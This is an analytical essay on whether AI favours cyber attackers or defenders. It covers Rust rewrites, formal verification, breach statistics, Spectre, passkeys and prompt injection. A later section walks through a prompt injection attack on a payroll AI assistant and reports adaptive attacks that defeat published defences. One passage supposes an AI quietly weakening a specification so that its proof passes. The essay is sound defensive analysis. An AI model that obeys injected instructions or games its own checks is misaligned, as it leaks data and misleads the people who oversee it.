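Since it isn't practical for Mozilla to rewrite all of Firefox's old C++ in Rust, its experience suggests writing new code in a safe language and changing old code where one change does the most good. Freezing Firefox's prototypes was one such change, since it blocked a whole line of attack without requiring a new language. Google's Chrome team has replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions, which makes sense because this code handles data from untrusted sources.

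Developers can also isolate old code in a compartment. Firefox runs some third-party libraries this way and checks the values that come out. But Mozilla reports that its AI search found a gap in those checks, so the barrier also needs to be correct.

AI has made rewriting much cheaper. A Rust version of curl appeared in November 2026, and its makers said they had spent $8,600 on it. AI agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. At the same price per line of C, translating ten million lines would cost about $465,000, far less than a team of programmers would charge.

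Stenberg is unimpressed because curl's thousands of tests and thorough documentation gave the agents an unusually complete description to copy. During those three weeks, curl's developers also made more than 200 bugfixes that the copy lacks, and someone would have to keep adding such fixes for decades. *dropping hyper* describes curl's own attempt at a partial change, a four-year experiment with an optional Rust library for web transfers, which the project abandoned. Cheap translation weakens the argument that a rewrite costs too much, but someone would still have to maintain the result.

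### Proving that a program obeys a rule

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes a similar case to Gaynor's but proposes a stronger remedy. It argues that defenders will lose if security remains a race to find flaws, because they must find every flaw while attackers need only one. It instead proposes *formal verification*, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a stated specification. Galois sells formal verification, and its claim that defenders lose the race is too strong. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders win once both sides find nearly every flaw. Even then, defenders would benefit from a way to exclude flaws without searching for them.

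A proof can cover an unlimited number of inputs. Suppose a program uses a number i to pick a cell from a table with cells numbered 0 to 63. It sets i to 0 at the start, and each request either leaves i alone, resets it to 0, or adds 1 after checking that i is below 63. Since i starts in range and none of these operations can take it out of range, we know without testing that it stays in range after any number of requests, in any order.

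The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a proof that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, the language closest to machine instructions. Because the specification covers everything the kernel does, the proof also rules out many common errors. A buffer overflow (writing past the end of a space in memory), for example, would make the kernel do something the specification doesn't permit.

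The proof took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines of C. At that rate, a proof of curl would take about 400 person-years, and a proof of a ten-million-line browser about 23,000. The real effort could be greater, because parts of a large program interact.

### What the proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembler code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were all correct. Users of seL4 no longer need to trust the compiler, at least if they use only moderate optimisation, because a tool now proves that the machine instructions match the C code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.

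Caches were central to Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. One form of Spectre works as follows:

1. A program correctly checks that a requested position lies inside a table before it reads that position. The attacker sends many valid requests, so the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
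2. The attacker asks for a position outside the table, where a secret is stored. While it waits for the outcome of the check, the processor reads the secret and uses it to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next.
3. The check fails and the processor discards its work, but a copy of the chosen place stays in the cache.
4. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one gives away one byte of the secret.

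Meltdown used the same trace in the cache to let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel processors. Neither attack needed a mistake in the program. Even with a valid proof that the program never returns data from outside the table, the attacker would still learn the secret, because the proof doesn't cover how long operations take. The attacker usually has to run code on the same machine, although code in a web page could be enough.

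Proofs remain useful despite such attacks, because an attacker must now find a gap in the assumptions instead of any mistake in thousands of lines of code. Researchers can also extend the proof. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on proving that seL4 prevents leaks through timing, and on a version for processors with several cores.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs suit AI well because they are hard to find but easy to check. A language model can propose a hundred wrong proofs before a correct one, and a small conventional program will reject all but the correct one. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls the model a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" and reports a marked improvement in formal proof beginning with the best models of late 2025.

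Results from 2026 support this. One AI system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4's proof. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) reports that Aleph prover, an AI agent, passed 94% of a test drawn from projects such as verified compilers. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) tested their own agent on five sets of problems in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, and it solved up to 100% of the problems in two of them.

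These scores overstate how close AI is to verifying a new kernel. People had already broken seL4's proof into thousands of smaller statements, and choosing those statements was a large part of the work. A proof with only 94% of its steps also doesn't establish its conclusion, though it shows where the remaining doubt lies.

The tests also leave out some of the hardest programs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks consist almost entirely of programs that do one thing at a time. If two processor cores each carry out ten steps on shared memory, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and the program has to be correct in all of them. According to *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), no single verifier handles all of C, despite decades of research.

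In a more practical trial, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and its proofs in SPARK, a form of Ada designed for verification. Such proofs rule out memory errors, runtime failures, and departures from a model of what the software should do. The paper reports that this kind of verification takes a lot of effort, much of it spent writing down the conditions to prove, choosing data representations that make proofs easier, and finding out why a proof attempt failed.

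Computation also costs money. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* calls the fees for using language models prohibitively high. Yao and colleagues cut costs by up to 30.9% compared with the strongest rival system. That saving is modest, but the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly. A developer also pays for a proof once, while attackers may search the same program for years.

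### Stating what the system should do

Even if proofs become easy to produce, somebody still has to write down what the program should do. Suppose the payslip website's specification reads "only a logged-in employee may open a payslip." A computer would accept a proof that the website with the missing ownership check meets this rule, because the specification omits that check too.

Even simple specifications are easy to get wrong. A programmer might specify that a name-sorting program must output a list in alphabetical order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets this requirement, because the programmer forgot to say that the output must contain the same names as the input. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof could make the proof easier by weakening the specification, perhaps without anyone noticing. For this reason, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*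 describes careful review and testing of specifications as more important than ever.

The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* ran into this limit. Some defects got past the prover, and only weaker checks caught them: test inputs with known answers, exchanges with other people's software, and human review of the specifications. An encryption program with one wrong constant, for instance, might handle memory perfectly and match a specification with the same wrong constant, but it couldn't exchange messages with anyone else's program.

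Some rules are much harder to specify than others. "Never read outside a table" is the same for every program and hardly anyone disputes it, so a language's designers can state it once and have the compiler enforce it. "No outsider gets administrator rights" requires some knowledge of the system. Who may read which payslip depends on the company, and the answer may change when the company reorganises its payroll office. This helps to explain curl's figures, since many of the flaws that Rust would not have prevented concern what curl in particular should do. It is also why Saxe's objection still holds even if proofs become easy to produce. AI can help by asking the payroll manager about cases the rules don't cover, but the manager has to decide.

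For rules that people manage to state, proof strengthens the premise that defenders find flaws no later than attackers. Proving a rule has the same effect as finding and repairing every flaw that breaks it, so attackers have none of those flaws left to use, however good their AI is. Nobody has to estimate how many there were or agree on what counts as one flaw, just as the argument about the table did not depend on how many ways there might be to leave it.

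Rice's theorem doesn't prevent developers from proving that a program lacks a kind of flaw. It rules out a method that works for every possible program, but developers need a proof only for the one they release. If some of the code is too hard to prove free of the flaw, they can simplify it. They must recheck the proof for each new version and sometimes repair it. If AI makes that easy enough, a project can reject any change without a valid proof, much as Gaynor's team rejected any database command that didn't go through SQLExecute.

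## AI-enabled attacks that need no undiscovered software flaw

Suppose the payslip website contains no flaw. Someone telephones the payroll office, claims to be a manager who has lost their phone, and persuades a clerk to reset the manager's password. The caller then logs in and downloads everybody's salaries. The website checks every request correctly, but the requests pass because it can't distinguish the caller from the manager. This contradicts the premise that a remote attacker can enter only through a flaw, unless "flaw" also covers the clerk and the reset procedure.

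### How break-ins begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has one of the broadest recent counts of how attackers get in. Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. This edition covers more than 22,000 breaches, meaning incidents in which data definitely reached someone who had no right to it, between November 2024 and October 2025. Leaving aside employees' errors and misuse of their own access, the main first steps were:

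| First step | Share of breaches | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | A flaw that is unknown, or known but unpatched |
| Phishing | 16% | Someone who acts on a deceptive message |
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 13% | A working password or other login |
| Pretexting | 6% | Someone who believes a made-up story, often over the phone |

One breach can fall under several headings, so these four routes cover at most 66% of the total. Flaws accounted for 20% a year earlier and have now overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years.

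The ranking depends on how one counts. Without pretexting, which Verizon added to the list this year, the share for credentials would have been 16% instead of 13%, because the two often occur together, as in the call to the payroll clerk. Attackers used credentials at some stage, not necessarily the start, in 39% of breaches, more than any other route.

Wrong settings and compromised suppliers overlap with these categories. Verizon attributes about 8% of all breaches to miscellaneous errors, which include misconfigured systems. It counts suppliers as involved in 48%, up from 30% the year before, but that figure includes cases where the supplier only sold a flawed program. Other cases need no flaw in any program the victim uses. In one campaign, attackers obtained the access tokens that Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database Salesforce, used to connect to its customers' Salesforce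 accounts. With these tokens, the attackers could copy data from those accounts.

If "flaw" means a mistake in a program, the premise is therefore false for a large share of recorded breaches. If it means any opening an attacker can use, including a wrong setting or a trusting clerk, the premise holds, but the rest of the argument becomes weaker. One patch can remove a programming mistake for all four hundred firms that use the payslip website, but no patch can fix their help desks, and each firm creates new openings whenever it hires someone or sets up an account.

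### How many break-ins need an unknown flaw

Verizon's 31% doesn't separate unknown flaws from those that victims could have patched. In September 2026, Google threat researchers Grunewald, Mazumdar and Vanderlee examined this difference in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, which covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Those 141 included only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

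Google's team uses "zero-day" for a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. It counted an average of 8 of these a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. If the totals for exploited vulnerabilities include all of these, zero-days fell from about 76% of exploited flaws in 2025 to 62% in 2026, while other exploited flaws rose from fewer than three a month to more than six. This fits the team's conclusion, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*, that the growth comes from the rapid use of serious flaws and not from "a flood of new zero-days". The researchers think that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and published demonstration code than look for new flaws.

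VulnCheck found a much lower share. It recorded nearly 500 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). For 23% of them, the earliest evidence of an attack dates from the day the flaw was published or before, down from 29% in 2025. VulnCheck's longer list includes older flaws that attackers had only just begun to use, which may explain much of the difference.

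If 23% of the break-ins that began with a flaw used an unknown one, unknown flaws started about 7% of Verizon's breaches. If 62% did, unknown flaws started about 19%. These are rough estimates, because Google and VulnCheck count flaws, not break-ins. Each flaw counts once, whether a spy agency uses it against a single embassy or a criminal group uses it to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, as happened in 2023 with an unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

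Verizon's sample is also limited to breaches that someone noticed and that reached a contributor, so it probably misses many intrusions by skilled spies, who have the most use for unknown flaws. Ransomware gangs, which lock up or steal data and demand payment, may be overrepresented because they publicise their victims. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI flaw-finding, so AI searches can't explain why flaws moved into first place. Verizon blames slow patching. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier.

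The argument about running out of flaws may still apply to more than the 7% to 19% of breaches, because every known flaw was once unknown. If developers find all flaws before release, as Buterin expects them to, attackers lose both known and unknown flaws, which eliminates the whole 31% of breaches. If developers find them after release, attackers lose the flaws only on machines whose owners install the patches. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether AI searches new code before release or old code already in use.

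### Which AI-found flaws attackers use

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help. By July 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for searching important software with Mythos Preview. Of these, 126 had become published CVEs, and VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only one. Patrick Garrity, who did the research, concluded that for now the best models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

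That conclusion is reasonable, but the 1.3% is weak evidence for it. The sample includes only flaws that somebody reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI keeps quiet about it, and if a victim later discovers the attack, there may be no sign that AI was involved. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes one such case, a zero-day exploit that its researchers believe an attacker developed with AI and planned to use on a wide scale. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack. The 1.3% could also still rise, because many of the 1,061 flaws were recent and the median exploited flaw in VulnCheck's catalogue was 80 days old when someone first used it.

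AI-found flaws also seem more dangerous than average. According to Markovic, half of the flaws that Google's team identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. The team thinks this is largely because research programmes mostly have AI search exposed and privileged parts of a system.

One of these flaws shows how a defender's discovery can help attackers. In early 2026 a research agent from Hacktron AI found a way to run commands, without logging in, on BeyondTrust products that companies use for remote support. Google saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. They stole data and installed hidden programs, some of which mined cryptocurrency. The flaw was public by then, but many customers probably hadn't had much time to install the fix.

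### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. He said the danger came from weaknesses people had "tolerated for far too long", which attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than from new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the time, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were fixing.

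Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers had connected programs designed for testing a company's own defences to cheap open models, or to closed models through illicit resellers. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. But the agency had seen attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses, with tools that did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do.

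Reducing the effort an attack takes can do a lot of harm, even without any new technique. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing some forgotten opening, such as a missed patch or a default password. A person who has time to check 50 machines has about a 5% chance of finding one. An AI agent that checks all 1,000 has a 63% chance. The company's defences haven't changed, but attackers' limited time no longer protects it. If the company closes every opening, the agent will find nothing however long it runs, so this is still a search through a finite set, unlike the contest between guns and armour.

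The NCSC's observation has its own bias, because investigators recognise a familiar weakness more easily than a new one, and some victims never learn how an attacker got in. It may also soon be out of date. The NCSC issued a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on 1 December, the same day that AISI published its Zero Energy results. Still, the evidence suggests that most victims of AI-assisted attacks in the autumn would have gained more from fixing known weaknesses than from finding unknown ones.

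### Deceiving people

No amount of work on a gate will stop a guard from being talked into opening it. Training makes people harder to deceive, but only by degrees. Verizon's report gives the example of a hospital that improves its training and cuts the share of staff who click on a simulated phishing message from 28% to 8%. Suppose a real attacker then writes to 50 of the staff. If each has an 8% chance of clicking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.92^50, or 98%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the hospital would need a click rate of about 0.1%.

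When training is the only defence, the success of deception seems to depend largely on how many messages attackers send, because some will get through if they send enough. But fifty copies of a clumsy message are easier to block than one good one, and the first person to spot the trick may warn the others. AI could help attackers with both number and quality. It can write a different message for each employee, in good English or any other language, and could in principle hold thousands of conversations at once. This ability matters most for pretexting, which usually needs someone to answer the victim's questions. Phone calls and text messages also seem to work better than email. In the simulations Verizon examined, their typical success rate was 40% higher, although this comes from only 35 campaigns.

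So far there is little sign that AI has made phishing more successful against organisations. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 users whom Anthropic had caught misusing Claude for cyberattacks between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques these users sought help with for getting into a network, 44% concerned phishing and 32% concerned exploiting flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches remained at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may improve poor writers' phishing messages, but not enough to fool more people. However, the constant share doesn't prove that phishing's success rate stayed the same, because the share would also stay level if phishing and all other attacks grew at the same rate. The study also doesn't cover people who used other companies' models, or who used Claude without getting caught.

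#### Logins that people cannot give away

Some defences don't depend on whether a person is fooled. Phishing-resistant login, which many websites offer in the form of passkeys, replaces the password with a secret that the user never sees:

1. When an employee registers with the payslip website, their phone creates a pair of keys for that website's address. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays on the phone or in the phone's protected backup.
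2. At each login, the website sends a random number. The browser adds the address of the page that is actually open, and the phone signs both with the private key that belongs to that address.
3. If the employee is on a convincing copy of the website at a different address, the phone has no key for that address and signs nothing.

A six-digit code sent by text message offers much weaker protection than a passkey, because the employee can type it into the fake page and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one. An employee with a passkey has nothing useful to type even if they fully believe the fake page, so more persuasive writing doesn't help the attacker, just as more requests don't help against a correct ownership check. The outcome again depends on whether the programs contain a mistake. Google began requiring physical security keys, which are based on the same principle,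 in early 2017. In 2018 it said that phishers had not taken over the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since then.

Passkeys protect only the login. The caller in the opening example could ask the clerk to register a new phone instead of resetting a password. A hostile program on the employee's computer could wait until the employee had logged in. A fraudster could also skip the account and persuade someone in finance to pay a false invoice. Companies can prevent some of these attacks by applying the same idea elsewhere. The software might require two colleagues to approve a new phone with their own passkeys, or require a second person to confirm a new supplier's account number before any payment. Such rules work only if the clerk cannot make exceptions, which is hard on an employee who really has lost a phone on a business trip.

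Saxe's imagined worm, which talks people into handing over passwords and card details, would therefore get fewer passwords if people used passkeys, but it could still talk them into spending their own money. Existing defences are also unevenly installed, much as patches are. Verizon reports that 37% of organisations in one set of data had an administrator's cloud account with no second login step, and a second step that resists phishing is even less common.

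### AI systems as targets

Companies increasingly give AI agents access to email, files and payment systems, which creates two kinds of opening for attackers. The first is ordinary software flaws, which developers can repair like any others. Google's team counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Half of the 2026 vulnerabilities were in programs that connect models to tools and to one another, such as Flowise and Langflow. Another 212 were in software that runs models and passes requests to them, and nearly a quarter of those came from problems such as missing login checks.

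*Prompt injection* means hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads. Suppose the payslip company gives its payroll office an AI assistant that can read email, look up payslips and send replies. An outsider sends an email containing an ordinary question and text telling the assistant to send the directors' payslips to an outside address. If the assistant treats this text as an instruction from the payroll office, it will send them, using access it legitimately has.

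Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, the flaw in Gaynor's old web application, because in both a system treats someone else's data as its owner's instructions. But in December 2025 David C, an NCSC specialist, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the resemblance is misleading. SQL injection can be fixed completely, because a program can keep the command separate from the visitor's text, as Gaynor's SQLExecute did.

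A language model does not strictly separate instructions from data. It receives a company's instructions and an outsider's email as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark the email as untrusted, but the marks are part of the same sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. No line of code decides what counts as an instruction, so developers can't fix the problem by correcting one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports David C's conclusion that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

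Prompt injection therefore casts doubt on the premises that flaws are finite and repairs last. The number of possible emails is finite, but if a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token email can take 10^5,000 forms. Dullien could prove something about every possible state of a small server because its code follows simple rules, but nobody has managed a comparable proof for the behaviour of a large language model. Developers can retrain a model to resist the hostile emails they know about, but they can't be sure it will resist a reworded version, or that the new training hasn't made some other email work.

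#### Lowering the success rate

Training can still make prompt injection much less likely to succeed. If a hostile email works with probability s, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k emails works with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | After 10 attempts | After 1,000 attempts | After 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
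| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | Practically 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

Making the model a hundred times more resistant forces the attacker to make about a hundred times as many attempts. The outcome therefore depends on how much effort each side puts in, which doesn't especially favour the defender, who has nothing like the advantage of encryption, where each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work. An attacker can also practise in private on the same model, or a similar one, and send only an attack that works.

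Attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed far more often than its published results suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards). Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Models have improved since then, but a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is still poor evidence of how well a defence will work against someone who can study it first.

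According to Infosecurity Magazine, David C thinks that filters and training are bound to fail. That is right if the aim is to eliminate the problem, but too harsh if it is to reduce losses. A company that receives ten hostile emails a year benefits a great deal if each has a 0.01% chance of working instead of 1%, though a company facing an automated campaign needs other defences as well.

#### Limiting what a deceived model can do

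David C's alternative starts from the older idea of the "confused deputy", a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its own greater privileges. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the advice to treat a language model as a "confusable" deputy and to design the surrounding system assuming that someone will confuse it.

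The simplest way to protect the payroll assistant is to give it only the access rights of the person whose email it is answering. The assistant can then open only the sender's own payslip, or none if the sender is an outsider. The website's ordinary ownership check enforces this, so it blocks access even if the hostile email tricks the assistant into requesting the directors' payslips.

This is not enough when the assistant works for someone with broad rights, such as the head of payroll, who wants it to read outside email and prepare a report on everyone's salaries. A more elaborate design uses two models. One receives only the request from the head of payroll and writes a plan. The other extracts facts from the outside emails but has no tools. A hostile email may therefore corrupt the facts, but it can't add a step to the plan. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each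 piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send salary data to an address taken from an outside email.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a system of this kind called CaMeL. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. That is a modest loss, but the test consisted of well-defined office tasks such as booking and sending messages. The loss is larger when an agent must decide what to do next from what it has just read, because the design prevents this. According to The Record, David C cites another proposal whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

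Like passkeys for people, these designs don't make a model harder to fool, but they remove what a fooled model could give away. Where a company can state the rule and ordinary code enforces it, attackers again have to look for flaws in that code, and developers can search it, repair it or prove it correct. The company still has to choose the right rule, which brings back the difficulty of specification. Some attacks can also do harm without breaking a rule. If an assistant ranks job applicants, for example, hidden text in a CV might get it to recommend a weak candidate, which breaks no rule because the assistant is allowed to recommend candidates.

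Many companies instead ask a person to approve each risky action. This helps if the requests are few and clear. An employee who has to approve 200 a day will soon stop reading them, and an attacker who has deceived the AI system can then get a harmful action approved.

### Forty-four effects and no single answer

AI affects so many routes into a system that it is hard to tell whether it favours attackers or defenders overall. Lohn tried to assess this systematically in 2025. He collected nine arguments from earlier research for why attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine for why defenders do, and 48 statements by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog about the character of cyber conflict. Lohn then considered how each would change as AI improved from its level at the time to expert level and beyond, and arrived at 44 expected effects. Some favour attackers, some favour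 defenders, and some features of cyber conflict stay the same. Lohn found no single answer and called the individual assessments preliminary.

Counting the 44 effects can't settle the matter, since one large effect may outweigh ten small ones. But the list does show how much of the contest doesn't depend on finding flaws. Attackers choose whom to attack, when, and for what purpose. Defenders have to keep their systems running while they repair them, and large organisations are slow to agree on changes. All of this would still be true if software had no flaws. Defenders would also keep several advantages, because they could still decide how their networks are laid out, watch what happens on them, and recover from backups after an attack.

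Lohn collected the arguments that attackers need only one success and that they must get through all the defences. These seem to contradict each other, but both can be true, because an attacker needs only one way into a network but usually has to take several further steps to reach anything valuable. Suppose an attack takes five steps after the first deception, and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each. The whole attack then succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 95% per step, the attack succeeds 77% of the time, without any new flaw. But if the defender also uses AI to watch the network, and has a 30% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, the success rate falls to 13%.
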